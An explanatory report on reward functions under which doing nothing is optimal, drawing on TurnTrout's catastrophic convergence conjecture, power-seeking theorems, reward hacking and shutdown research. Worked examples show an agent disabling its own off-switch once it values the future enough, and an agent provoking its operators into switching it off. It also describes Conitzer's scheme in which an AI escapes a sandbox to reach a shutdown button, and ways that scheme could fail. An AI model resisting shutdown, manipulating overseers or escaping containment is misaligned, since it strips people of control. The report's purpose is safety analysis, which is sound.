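# Reward functions for which inaction is optimal, and why avoiding action is not automatically safe

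## The claim, the objection, and what doing nothing can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from a numerical score. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. Designers write it as a stand-in for what they actually want, so it typically rewards some accomplishment, such as winning a game or holding a room at a steady temperature. But a designer can also write a reward function under which the agent scores highest by leaving the world alone. This case matters for AI safety because an agent that does nothing seems like the least dangerous kind, if also the least useful. If even that agent can be part of a disaster, then "do nothing when in doubt" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

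*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) uses a reward function for which inaction is optimal as an example of a goal that does not match human wishes but causes no catastrophe. (TurnTrout is the researcher Alex Turner's username on LessWrong, a discussion forum.) A reader with the username Pattern objected that giving this reward function to an asteroid-defence system, or shutting the system down at the wrong moment, could itself be catastrophic. To work out whether the two claims conflict, we first need to define "optimal".

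### Reward, policies and optimality

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines it with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each state-action pair, and the probabilities of each possible next state. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. At each step, the agent observes the state, picks an action and collects the reward, and the process moves to the next state. The most important action here is the no-op, in which a running agent leaves its environment alone for one step. The environment can still change during a no-op, as when a ball already in the air keeps falling.

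A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the inaction policy assigns the no-op to every state. Comparing policies requires reducing an endless stream of rewards to a single number. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, does this by multiplying a reward that arrives n steps from now by γⁿ. One point per step forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points when γ is 0.9 and 100 points when γ is 0.99. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to future rewards. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected discounted total of the rewards it earns starting from that state.

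A policy is optimal when its value is at least as high as that of every other policy, whatever the starting state. This definition allows ties, so inaction can be optimal without being the only optimal policy. If the reward is always zero, the inaction policy is optimal, but so is every other policy, including destructive ones. An agent that optimises this reward may happen to do nothing, but the reward gives it no incentive to. If the reward is instead −1 for every action except the no-op, which still gives zero, inaction is the only optimal policy. It earns zero from every state, while any other policy acts in at least one state and from there loses a point it can't recover.

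Whether inaction is optimal can also depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose a machine has one lever. Pulling it gives the agent a reward of −2 now and +3 at the next step, and every later reward is zero. Until the agent pulls, the no-op gives zero reward and leaves the lever available; afterwards, the no-op is the only action left. Pulling now is worth −2 + 3γ and never pulling is worth 0, so the two tie at γ = 2/3. At γ = 0.5, pulling is worth −0.5, so inaction is the only optimal policy. At γ = 0.9, it is worth +0.7, so the agent pulls.

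A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at every discount factor γ from some threshold below 1 upwards, so it stays optimal as the agent gives more weight to the future. For the lever machine, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to pull. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has at least one such policy, and Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a short proof. The value of a fixed policy solves a system of linear equations, which makes it a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or crosses zero only finitely often. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is a last crossing below 1, after which the ranking of policies never changes and the best policy stays optimal. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) likewise concludes that the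 whole range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy; the lever machine has two such segments.

Another way to handle long horizons is to drop discounting and compare policies by their average reward per step. This criterion is too coarse for questions about inaction. Pulling the lever earns a net point and then nothing forever, so its long-run average is zero, the same as never pulling. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best possible average, as Grand-Clément and Petrik note, but the converse is false. In the lever machine, inaction has the best possible average but is not Blackwell-optimal.

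TurnTrout doesn't specify a discount factor in the remark about inaction. But the same post defines an aligned reward function using Blackwell-optimal policies, so TurnTrout probably means that inaction is optimal even for an agent that cares a great deal about the future. The lever agent at γ = 0.5 would not qualify. It does nothing because it is short-sighted, and it would pull levers if a designer raised γ to 0.9.

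### The conjecture and its exceptions

The conjecture, which dates from 14 February 2020, is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Power here means a general ability to achieve goals, and a catastrophe is, roughly, something that destroys people's ability to get what they want. The reasoning is that achieving most goals takes resources, and resources that one agent holds are unavailable to others. TurnTrout gives the example of two agents that are each rewarded for drinking coffee. They have identical reward functions but still compete, because a cup that one drinks is a cup the other cannot have. A capable agent with almost any goal would do better with more control over the world, and it would tend to take that control from people even if it bore them no ill will.

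The post bases this on two claims. The first is that as long as humans still control the future, humanity's long-run prospects of getting what it wants remain reasonably good, so no catastrophe has happened. The second, of which TurnTrout is "fairly sure", is that, realistically, an agent has an incentive to take control from humans only to gain power for its own goal.

The conjecture is narrower than the sentence suggests. TurnTrout means it to apply to a single smart AI acting in the real world, or in another sufficiently complex environment with several agents, so an agent that plays perfect tic-tac-toe is not a counterexample. It does not cover risks from many people deploying many such agents. It concerns impact alignment, which is whether what the agent does to the world is good for its principals (the people it is supposed to serve), rather than intent alignment, which is whether the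 agent is trying to do what those people want. TurnTrout first wrote the post in terms of "outer alignment", which is whether the training objective itself is right, but later called that a mistake and changed it.

Within this scope, the post names two kinds of reward function that do not fit the conjecture. One is a reward function "for which inaction is the only optimal policy", which TurnTrout calls "unaligned" (quotation marks in the original) and non-catastrophic. The other is an "evil" reward function that places intrinsic value on harming people. Its optimal policy is catastrophic, but the incentive to seek power does not explain the catastrophe, because harm is the goal itself.

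TurnTrout also concedes in passing that an AI could set off a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. Agents can therefore cause catastrophes for reasons other than power-seeking, and the conjecture is only that power-seeking is usually what makes catastrophic policies optimal.

Later work has examined that "usually". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that certain symmetries in an environment are enough for optimal policies to tend to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but questions how much it predicts, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. Neither result directly addresses the inaction exception. Optimal policies can tend to seek power across reward functions even if inaction is optimal for some of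 them.

In a comment under TurnTrout's post, Joe Collman objected to the wording of the official claim, which has the form "X tend to Y because of Z". Collman compared it to the claim that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen. That is true, but it doesn't follow that they would tend to live if they had oxygen, since plenty of other things on the moon would kill them. Similarly, one could accept that unaligned goals tend to produce catastrophe through power-seeking and still expect catastrophe from an unaligned agent that sought no power. Collman took TurnTrout to mean that, for non-evil goals, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason, and proposed making this stronger claim the official one. Collman worried that readers would accept the weaker claim and then draw conclusions that only the stronger one supports.

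The inaction reward shows that this point is more important than Collman suggested by calling it a nit-pick. An agent that always chooses the no-op seeks no power, and its goal is not evil. Collman's wording therefore implies that its optimal policy is not catastrophic, while the official wording implies nothing about that policy. Under Collman's stronger version, the idle agent's harmlessness is a consequence of the theory rather than an illustration of it, so a single idle agent with a catastrophic policy would refute that version.

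### The asteroid objection

In a comment, Pattern quotes the sentence about inaction and responds with the example of a system that exists to prevent a catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact. Replacing that system's reward with the inaction reward, or shutting the system down at a critical time, "could be a catastrophic act". Nobody replied to the comment.

Pattern claims that replacing the reward function or shutting down the agent, both things that people do, could be catastrophic. The comment does not call the inaction policy or the reward function itself catastrophic, and "could" limits the claim to some cases. The comment ties the shutdown to a critical moment but puts no such condition on replacing the reward function, perhaps because a new one stays in place until someone notices it.

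The exchange contains four claims: there are reward functions for which inaction is the only optimal policy, these functions are unaligned, they are non-catastrophic, and installing one can be a catastrophic act. Pattern makes only the last claim and disputes none of the others outright.

Such reward functions provably exist, and the one-point penalty on every action is a simple example. Thorstad (2026) gives a similar one in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the formal power-seeking results. In an environment taken from Turner and colleagues, the agent starts at a junction and can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Thorstad gives the shutdown state a reward of 3 per step, the better states on the left 2 and the better states on the right 1, so the agent does best by shutting itself down. If the 3 is swapped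 with one of the 1s, it does best by going right. The theorems count such swaps, and at least as many favour each room as favour shutdown, because the rooms have more states that could receive the high reward. Thorstad argues that this count reveals little about any actual agent, which optimises the values it has and not the shuffled versions. That seems right for the inaction reward, because a designer who wants an idle agent writes the reward on purpose, however rare it would be in a random shuffle.

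The claim that these reward functions are unaligned depends on TurnTrout's definition, under which a reward function is aligned if all of its Blackwell-optimal policies do what we want. People rarely build an agent to do nothing.

The claim that the inaction reward is non-catastrophic is of a different kind, and it is where the conflict with Pattern begins. The outcome depends on the starting state and the transition probabilities as well as the reward function. A program that sorts photographs becomes useless to its owner if it is given the one-point penalty. If the only system that can protect a city from an asteroid is given the same penalty, it also chooses the no-op at every step, and the asteroid hits the city. If "non-catastrophic" means that the reward function leads to no catastrophe in any environment, Pattern's case threatens the claim. If it means that the agent does not itself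 cause a catastrophe, both sentences can be true, and the blame falls on whoever made the swap.

The asteroid case also shows a gap between TurnTrout's two sub-claims. One is that people who keep control over the future have not suffered a catastrophe, and the other explains why an agent would take that control away. If the defence system stays idle while a large asteroid approaches, people will lose control of their future without any agent taking it from them. The power-grid remark shows that TurnTrout knew some catastrophes involve no power-seeker, and the official wording allows the asteroid case as another exception. Collman's wording allows no exceptions, so whether the asteroid case is a counterexample to it depends on whether the idle policy counts as causing the impact.

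### Five ways of doing nothing

Pattern's two routes, swapping the reward and throwing the switch, both end with an asteroid system that does nothing, but only the first leaves an agent running. "Doing nothing" can mean at least five things: a running agent chooses the no-op, people never deploy the agent, people deploy it and then switch it off, the agent refuses a particular request, or the agent hands control back to people so that they can decide.

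Suppose the system consists of telescopes, an interceptor rocket and an agent that decides when to launch. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a launch would work only within the next few weeks.

| Kind of doing nothing | State of the system | What the crew knows | What becomes of the asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running agent chooses the no-op | Everything has power; the agent launches nothing | Perhaps nothing is amiss, since the system looks healthy | It hits, unless someone notices in time and overrides the agent |
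| Nobody ever deployed the agent | There is no system | That this system does not protect them | It hits, unless people built some other defence |
| Operators switched the agent off | The hardware stands dark | That the system is off | It hits, unless they restart the system in time |
| The agent refuses an order to launch | Everything runs, and the agent answers no | That the agent will not launch | It depends on whether they can launch without the agent |
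| The agent hands control back | Telescopes and rocket work; people decide | That the decision is theirs | It misses if they can aim and launch in time |

Much of the difference lies in what people know. If a town's defence system chooses the no-op without anyone noticing, people may have stopped looking for other protection years ago, whereas they would have had every reason to look if the town had never had a system. Of the five arrangements, this one can therefore leave people worst placed to help themselves, even though the agent is running perfectly and its hardware is sound.

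The arrangements are also modeled differently. The inaction policy is a choice made inside a given decision process. A world in which nobody deployed the agent contains no such choice, so it needs a separate model. Being off is usually modeled as a state, and in the environment that Thorstad borrows, the shutdown state leads only back to itself. Thorstad shows that the result of the counting argument depends heavily on this modeling choice. If we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave, the same argument now suggests that most agents would enter the network. From the outside, an agent that counts sheep forever affects the world about as little as one in permanent shutdown. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would value the two alike, but points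 out that anyone who gives this reply has given up counting options as a way to predict whether agents avoid shutdown.

Refusing an order and handing over control are actions, not no-ops. A refusal sends people a message and a handover changes who decides next, so each alters the environment and would lose a point under a reward that penalises every action. Shutting down can also be an action. Thorstad's agent, for example, has to move from the junction into the shutdown state to collect its 3 points per step. An asteroid system that optimised a reward with the one-point penalty would therefore leave the order to launch unanswered and keep running, rather than refuse, pass the controls to the crew or turn itself off. It would also lose a point for warning that an asteroid was coming.

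## When a reward function makes inaction the only optimal policy

The one-point penalty keeps an agent idle because acting never brings it any reward. Most reward functions are harder to judge because they reward some things and penalize others, and the consequences come later. An exact test covers all of them, and several reward functions that seem to keep an agent idle fail it. The worked examples below, including their numbers and calculations, are original to this report.

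### Testing one action at a time

Write V₀(s) for the value of the inaction policy from state s. Now let the agent deviate once. In state s it takes some action a, and from the next step on it idles forever. Inaction is the only optimal policy exactly when every such deviation, in every state, is worth less than idling throughout. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the condition is

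r(s, no-op) + γ · E[V₀(next state) after the no-op] > r(s, a) + γ · E[V₀(next state) after a]

for every state s and every action a other than the no-op. E stands for the expected value, and the left side is simply V₀(s). Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, uses the standard term "advantage" for the gain from taking an action once and then continuing with a policy, compared with following the policy straight away. In those terms, every action except the no-op must have a negative advantage over inaction.

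This test also covers long plans in which the first few actions lose a little and a later one gains a lot, because it applies in every state, including those the plan passes through. If the condition holds and a plan ends in idling, the agent would do better to leave out the last action before the idling. The action before that then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning removes it too, until no actions remain. For plans that never end, discounting makes the distant part negligible, so the conclusion is the same.

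The inequality has to be strict, because a tie in even one state would make another policy optimal as well.

The one-point penalty satisfies this condition, as does any other flat penalty c on every action except the no-op, because the left side is 0 and the right side is −c. This holds at every discount factor, so inaction is also the only Blackwell-optimal policy.

A reward function can also give a large immediate reward for an action and still make inaction the only optimal policy. Suppose an agent looks after a sealed tank. Opening the tank earns 8 points at once, but nobody can reseal it, and the agent loses a point per step from the next step on. Opening is therefore worth 8 − γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is −1, so the agent leaves the tank alone. At γ = 0.5 it is 7, so the agent opens it. The break-even point is γ = 8/9. Inaction is Blackwell-optimal because it is optimal for every γ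 above that point, unlike with the lever machine, where only a short-sighted agent stayed idle.

One of Batra's lemmas leads to a way to construct all such reward functions. Pick any number v(s) for each state, and set the reward for action a in state s to v(s) − γ · E[v(next state) after a]. Batra proves that every action in every state is then optimal, because the immediate reward exactly cancels whatever the action gains or loses later, and that no other reward functions make every action optimal. Then subtract a positive amount from the reward for every action except the no-op. Inaction becomes the only optimal policy, and every reward function that passes the test can be built this way, with V₀ as v. For the tank at γ = 0.9, v is 0 while the seal holds and −10 afterwards. A reward of 9 would make opening exactly as good as inaction, and subtracting 1 gives the 8 points in the example.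 Since v can be anything, nobody can recognise these reward functions just by checking whether they reward action.

As the asteroid case showed, passing the test does not determine what happens in the world while the agent idles. Batra proves more generally that two environments can have the same optimal actions under every reward of the form r(s, a) and still differ in how likely each next state is, so knowing all the optimal actions may not be enough to predict what will happen.

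### Ng and Russell's matrix form

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave a compact version of the test in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for reward functions that would make that behaviour optimal. Their basic version covers rewards that depend only on the state. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a policy that takes the same action everywhere, which is just what the inaction policy does. With the subscript 0 for the no-op, it reads

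(P₀(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − γP₀)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every state i and every action a other than the no-op. If it holds, inaction is optimal. If it holds with > in place of ≥, inaction is the only optimal policy.

R is a column that lists the reward of each state. P₀ is a table of the chances of moving between states during a no-op, and P₀(i) is its row for state i. Pₐ(i) is the corresponding row for action a. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse (I − γP₀)⁻¹ equals I + γP₀ + γ²P₀² + …, and its entries give the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted, for an agent that idles from a given start. Multiplying these visits by the rewards gives V₀. The whole expression is therefore the expected reward from the next step on if the agent idles now, minus the expected reward if it takes action a now and idles afterward. The reward of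 the current state does not appear, because the agent collects it either way. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cancel it in the first lines of the derivation.

For example, an agent might receive a reward of 1 for each step in which a room is tidy and 0 for each step in which it is untidy, with γ = 0.9. If the agent idles, a tidy room has a 10% chance of becoming untidy at each step, and an untidy room stays untidy. The expected discounted reward from idling, V₀, is therefore 5.26 starting from a tidy room and 0 starting from an untidy one. Cleaning always makes the room tidy by the next step. In the untidy room, with the tidy state listed first, the transition probabilities are (0, 1) for the no-op and (1, 0) for cleaning. Subtracting the cleaning row from the no-op row gives (−1, 1), and multiplying this by V₀ gives −5.26. The result is negative, so inaction isn't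 optimal in the untidy room, and the agent cleans.

Rewards on states alone also cannot make inaction the only optimal policy when the agent can make a change and undo it in a world that otherwise stands still. For example, if a door stays as it is unless the agent opens or closes it, a closed door has to be worth more than an open one, or the agent would open it, and an open door has to be worth more than a closed one, or the agent would close it. No reward on states can satisfy both requirements, so the reward function has to penalize the action itself. A designer could instead have the state record what the agent did last, but that amounts to penalizing actions again.

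Komanduru and Honorio describe the same obstacle geometrically. The first two factors in the condition form one arrow for each state and alternative action. Some reward function makes the policy the only optimal one if and only if all the arrows lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. For the door, the two arrows point in opposite directions, so no such plane exists.

### Idling by accident

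A designer can also produce an idle agent by accident. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 on its tenth action and then ends, and γ is 0.9. To discourage wasted effort, the designer adds a small penalty c to each action. At the start, the reward is nine steps away, so its discounted value is 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. The discounted penalties for ten actions add up to c(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹), or about 6.51c. With a penalty of 0.05 per action, the total is 0.326, so doing the task yields a net return of about 0.06. Raising the penalty to 0.06 brings the total to 0.391, slightly more than the reward's discounted value, and the agent never begins. The break-even penalty is about 0.0595.

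With a penalty of 0.06 per action, the agent does nothing from the start, but it isn't following the inaction policy, which would idle in every state. If someone else performs the first action, the remaining nine are worth about 0.063 to the agent, so it finishes the job. A tester who only started the agent at the beginning might wrongly conclude that it idles everywhere. Inaction is the only optimal policy in all states only if the penalty is more than 1 point per action, because then even the last step isn't worth taking.

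The same example shows why the test has to cover every state. With a penalty of 0.05 per action, acting once at the start and then idling loses 0.05, so the starting state passes. The test fails only in the state just before the tenth action, where acting gains 0.95.

The idleness at 0.06 also disappears if the agent is more patient. At γ = 0.95 the task is worth about 0.15, so a Blackwell-optimal agent does it. Many safety proposals replace the cost per action with a penalty on changing the world, which can keep an agent idle in the same way if the designer sets it too high.

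### Rewards that only seem to favour inaction

If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, so what the agent does depends on how its software breaks ties. Komanduru and Honorio call this reward a degenerate solution.

This indifference does not make the agent safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which measures what the designers want. A constant proxy, such as the zero reward, is unhackable whatever the true reward is, because no change of policy raises it, but it also gives the agent no guidance. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose its actions at random, any other unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

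When inaction ties with other policies, a tiny penalty on each action makes inaction the only optimal policy. Rewards on states need more care, because a designer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Komanduru and Honorio show that the number of observations needed to be confident that a policy is optimal grows with the inverse square of the margin by which it beats the alternatives. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the data needed, and a margin of zero would take infinitely many observations. A flat penalty on actions avoids this problem because it makes inaction optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

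Rewarding the agent for an unchanged world works less well than a reward that is always zero. If the agent earns 1 point for every step in which the world matches a snapshot taken at the start, it acts to undo each change, as in the tidy room example. To stop it from cleaning, the designer would have to penalize each cleaning by more than 4.74 points, which is the value of a restored room one step later. If people cause the untidiness, the agent also gains by keeping them out, although the designer wanted it to leave things alone. Locking the door permanently at the start would raise its expected total from 5.26 to 10. Comparing the world with what it would have been without the agent, rather than with a snapshot, removes this incentive but creates other difficulties.

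If the designer wants the agent to stay idle, a reward of 1 for each idle step works as long as the agent runs forever. But suppose an idle agent has a 1% chance per step of being switched off, after which it earns nothing. It can give up one step's reward to disable the switch, and then idle without that risk. With discount factor γ, leaving the switch alone is worth 1/(1 − 0.99γ), and disabling it is worth γ/(1 − γ).

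| Discount factor γ | Idle and leave the switch alone | Disable the switch, then idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9 |
| 10/11, about 0.909 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 |

Setting the two values equal gives 0.99γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0, whose root below 1 is 10/11. Below that discount factor the agent idles, and above it the agent first takes control of its own switch. An agent that passed every test at γ = 0.9 would therefore tamper with the switch if a designer later raised the discount factor to 0.95. For a switch-off chance of p per step, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(1 + √p). Even at p = 0.0001, the threshold is only about 0.990. It is below 1 for any p above zero, so the Blackwell-optimal policy is always to disable the switch.

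A reward of 1 point for idling and a penalty of 1 point for acting differ by a constant 1 point per step, so they rank all policies identically for an agent that nobody can switch off. The constant matters once a switch exists. The agent rewarded for idling stops receiving points when someone switches it off. The agent penalized for acting gets zero whether it is idle or off, so it would lose a point by disabling the switch and gain nothing.

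The rewarded agent fits an argument by Stuart Russell, quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026). Russell argues that a machine with the goal of fetching coffee will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He expects this of "more or less" any definite objective, and Conitzer stresses the words "more or less." A fixed penalty on actions is one exception. A reward for being switched off goes further, because it gives the agent a reason to seek shutdown.

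But such an agent may not wait to be switched off. Suppose it earns 1 point for every step in the off state and nothing before, with the same 1% chance per step that its operators switch it off while it idles. At γ = 0.99, idling has an expected return of about 49.7. If the agent can alarm the operators so badly that they switch it off at once, its return is 99. No discount factor makes idling better than provoking them, because provocation carries no penalty and the agent earns points only once it is off. The agent's incentive to behave badly grows with how reliably people respond by switching it off.

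Conitzer nevertheless sees a use for the goal of being switched off, as a safeguard in case an AI turns out more capable than its makers expected. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to do useful work. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are software enclosures that limit what it can reach. The makers deliberately leave the inner one weak enough that an AI with any ability they would worry about can escape it and reach a shutdown button. For example, they might set up a web page that releases the AI if it manages to visit. An AI with such abilities shuts itself down before it does anything else, while one without them can't reach the button and does the useful work instead. Conitzer credits Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* with closely related ideas, including offering the AI access to the button in exchange for finished tasks.

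Most of Conitzer's paper is about how this scheme could fail. An AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off. If its goal is to press the button, it may find a way to press it without shutting down, and then gather resources to make certain the press counted. An AI whose goal is to be off may find a worse way to shut down than pressing the button. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the AI aims to shut down by pressing the button. He also sketches a proof that the scheme works, but only under strong assumptions, including that capabilities never jump past the inner sandbox in one step and that developers stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down.

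One of Conitzer's scenarios is directly relevant to the asteroid system. The AI fails for years to reach its shutdown button, and people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, before it finally succeeds. It harms nobody on the way to the button, and the shutdown is exactly what its makers asked for. The damage comes from losing the AI's work, and whether people can cope depends on what that work was and what can replace it.

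### How rare such reward functions are

The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues may seem to imply that reward functions favouring inaction are rare. In the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, each room is favoured by at least as many shuffles of the rewards as shutdown is. In a simpler case, an agent chooses once between nine rooms and an off state and stays where it chose forever, with a different reward in each of the ten places. The off state is best in one out of ten shuffles. With 99 rooms, it is best in one out of a hundred.

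The theorems are less informative about the inaction policy itself. Turner and colleagues note that an agent that maximises its average reward tends not to remain forever in any particular state that leads back to itself, such as the spot in the middle of a room where a robot stands idle. The robot may still pass through that spot or stand idle somewhere else. The theorems also work by shuffling rewards among states, so they don't cover a flat penalty on actions. For the door that the agent can open and close, the share of state rewards that make inaction the only optimal policy is exactly zero, yet a designer can make it the only optimal policy by penalising actions. How rare such reward functions are therefore depends on which kind one counts.

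Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to the counting itself. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an agent, so they describe what could happen if nobody applied any judgment. Predicting what real agents will do requires knowing which reward functions designers are likely to choose. In the later paper, Thorstad compares the situation to a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If someone values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, shuffling can reverse those values, but that doesn't mean the person narrowly escaped becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more shuffles that favor crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to be a criminal.

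Thorstad also argues that people have drawn too strong a conclusion from the theorems, which are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent could do both without seeking enough power to disempower humanity, and it could use the options it keeps to benefit people.

These objections are convincing for a designer who deliberately penalizes every action, but they don't show that designers will get the penalty right. A designer could easily reward inaction instead of penalizing action, and the table shows that this mistake turns an idle agent into one that disables its own switch. The theorems don't measure how often designers make plausible mistakes like this one, which matters more than the frequency of random shuffles.

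### What a program actually does with its reward

An optimal policy earns as much reward as its reward function allows. Tom Murphy's game-playing program, which he presented in 2013, came closer to this than most because it searched directly for inputs that would raise a score. It first analysed a recording of a person playing a Nintendo game and picked out values in the console's memory that tended to go up. It then tried possible button presses and kept those that raised these values. It played Tetris badly, and when the blocks had piled up almost to the top and the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

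Pausing is an action, though people often describe this as a machine that learned to do nothing. A no-op at that moment would have let the piece fall and ended the game. Leaving everything alone made sense only after the program had pressed a button that froze its environment. This is closer to the agent that locks the door to keep the room tidy than to the inaction policy. The program avoided losing because its score would have suffered when the game ended, not because anyone had told it to.

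Most current systems don't search in this way. Training adjusts a neural network's connections to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, TurnTrout argues that a network trained like this need not come to care about the reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was computing at that moment, such as how to recognise rubbish and move the robot's arm towards it. If the robot later works out that the button produces reward, this gives it no reason to press the button itself, because training has strengthened only habits concerned with rubbish.

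Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning procedure ends up with an optimal policy, but they typically require the agent to keep trying every action. TurnTrout points out that a real machine that did this would soon destroy itself, so the guarantees don't apply to real machines. TurnTrout's essay deals mainly with methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the world. One commenter agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but doubted that they would depart from the reward in the particular ways TurnTrout expects.

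Training can produce an idle agent even when the reward function favours acting, as the ten-action task shows. With a penalty of 0.05 per action, always acting until the task is done is worth about 0.06 and never acting is worth 0. If an untrained agent acts on a coin flip at each step, it takes longer to reach the reward for finishing, and its behaviour is worth about −0.07. Idling then looks better than acting at the start, because the agent's later delays would waste any early progress. A learning procedure that reinforces what looks better could settle on idleness before it discovers that steady work is worth more. It could also recover if the agent still sometimes reaches the later steps and learns to finish from there, so the reward function alone does not determine the outcome.

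An agent can also learn to act when its reward function makes inaction optimal. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. Given plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests, because it had learned to collect keys, which had gone along with earning reward during training. An agent trained under a flat penalty on actions could likewise learn something that only resembled inaction, such as leaving alone the particular controls it encountered in training. On a new control panel it might start pressing buttons, even though inaction was still the only optimal policy. Thorstad expects such errors to become fewer and smaller as systems train on broader data, and argues that no known example comes close to the scale a catastrophe would require. This is somewhat reassuring about agents that might seize power, but less so about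 a protective system, where one wrong button or one missed launch could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Instructions in words have the same weakness. Conitzer considers a language model that has learned in training to complete every objective it receives. Its operators tell it to shut down quickly and, only if that fails, to work on a second task. The model may delay the shutdown until it has finished the second task, perhaps making large changes to the world in the process.

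The effect of replacing a reward function, as in the first half of Pattern's objection, depends on how the system uses it. A program that searches with its score function, as Murphy's did, behaves differently from the next step on. A trained network with fixed weights doesn't use its reward function at all, so an asteroid-defence system of that kind would keep launching interceptors after being given the inaction reward, until someone retrained it.

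## Whether an agent that does nothing is aligned

Whether a system that stays idle under the inaction reward is aligned depends on the definition of "aligned". Researchers use several, and two cases show how they differ. In the first, the asteroid-defence system idles while an asteroid approaches. In the second, the wardens of a nature reserve want their maintenance robot to touch nothing while rare birds nest. The robot loses a point for every action, so it touches nothing, as the wardens want, but under some definitions it still isn't aligned.

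### What people want the agent to do

TurnTrout calls a reward function aligned if all of its Blackwell-optimal policies do what we want. The inaction reward has only one Blackwell-optimal policy, which is to do nothing, so it is aligned exactly when people want the agent to do nothing. It is unaligned for the asteroid system, because people want that system to launch, but aligned for the robot, because the wardens want it to stand still. A reward that is always zero is unaligned in both cases because it makes every policy optimal, including driving over the nests.

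A stricter test comes from Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, who compare the agent's policy with the best one available. Let R be the reward function that captures what people want, V*(s) the highest value any policy can earn under R from state s, and V(s) the value under R of what the agent actually does. The agent is ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

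and exactly aligned if ε is 0. In other words, ε is the most that people could lose by having this agent instead of a perfect one.

In the tidy-room example, suppose the reward of 1 per tidy step is what the owner wants, and γ = 0.9. An agent that cleans at every step earns 10 from a tidy room and 9 from an untidy one. An idle agent earns 5.26 and 0, which is 4.74 and 9 less. The idle agent is therefore ε-value aligned only if the owner tolerates a loss of 9. Since no policy can earn more than 10, almost any policy would qualify at that tolerance.

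Brown and colleagues also derive a condition for exact alignment from the reward functions alone. Every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward must also be optimal for the human's. With the inaction reward, the agent is therefore exactly aligned whenever inaction is among the best things it could do, even if it ties with something else. The reserve robot passes this strictest test if touching nothing is best in every state. It fails if a fire could break out near the nests and it could put the fire out, because the wardens would want it to act in that state. It also fails if it is still idle when the birds have left and the paths need mending. Brown and colleagues define alignment relative to a particular environment, so a robot that is aligned in a reserve where nothing can go wrong may be misaligned in another.

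### What the agent is trying to do

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want, and misaligned if it is not. This definition does not depend on results. His stereotypical bad case is an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity, for example by filling the future with paperclips.

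Christiano's definition requires an agent to try to do whatever its operator wants. An agent that idles because its reward function penalizes actions works against nobody, but it isn't trying to do what anybody wants, so by this definition it is misaligned. The same is true of the reserve robot. It does what the wardens want, but only because their wishes happen to match its reward. If they asked it to mend a fence, it would go on standing there.

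An intent-aligned agent can also let everyone die by doing nothing. Suppose two asteroid-defense systems both leave the interceptor on the ground. One does so because launching reduces its reward by a point. The other is trying to protect the city but miscalculates the asteroid's path and concludes that it doesn't need to launch. Their command logs are identical and the asteroid hits in both cases, but the second system is intent aligned because Christiano treats mistakes as failures of knowledge or ability. A better telescope might fix the second system but not the first.

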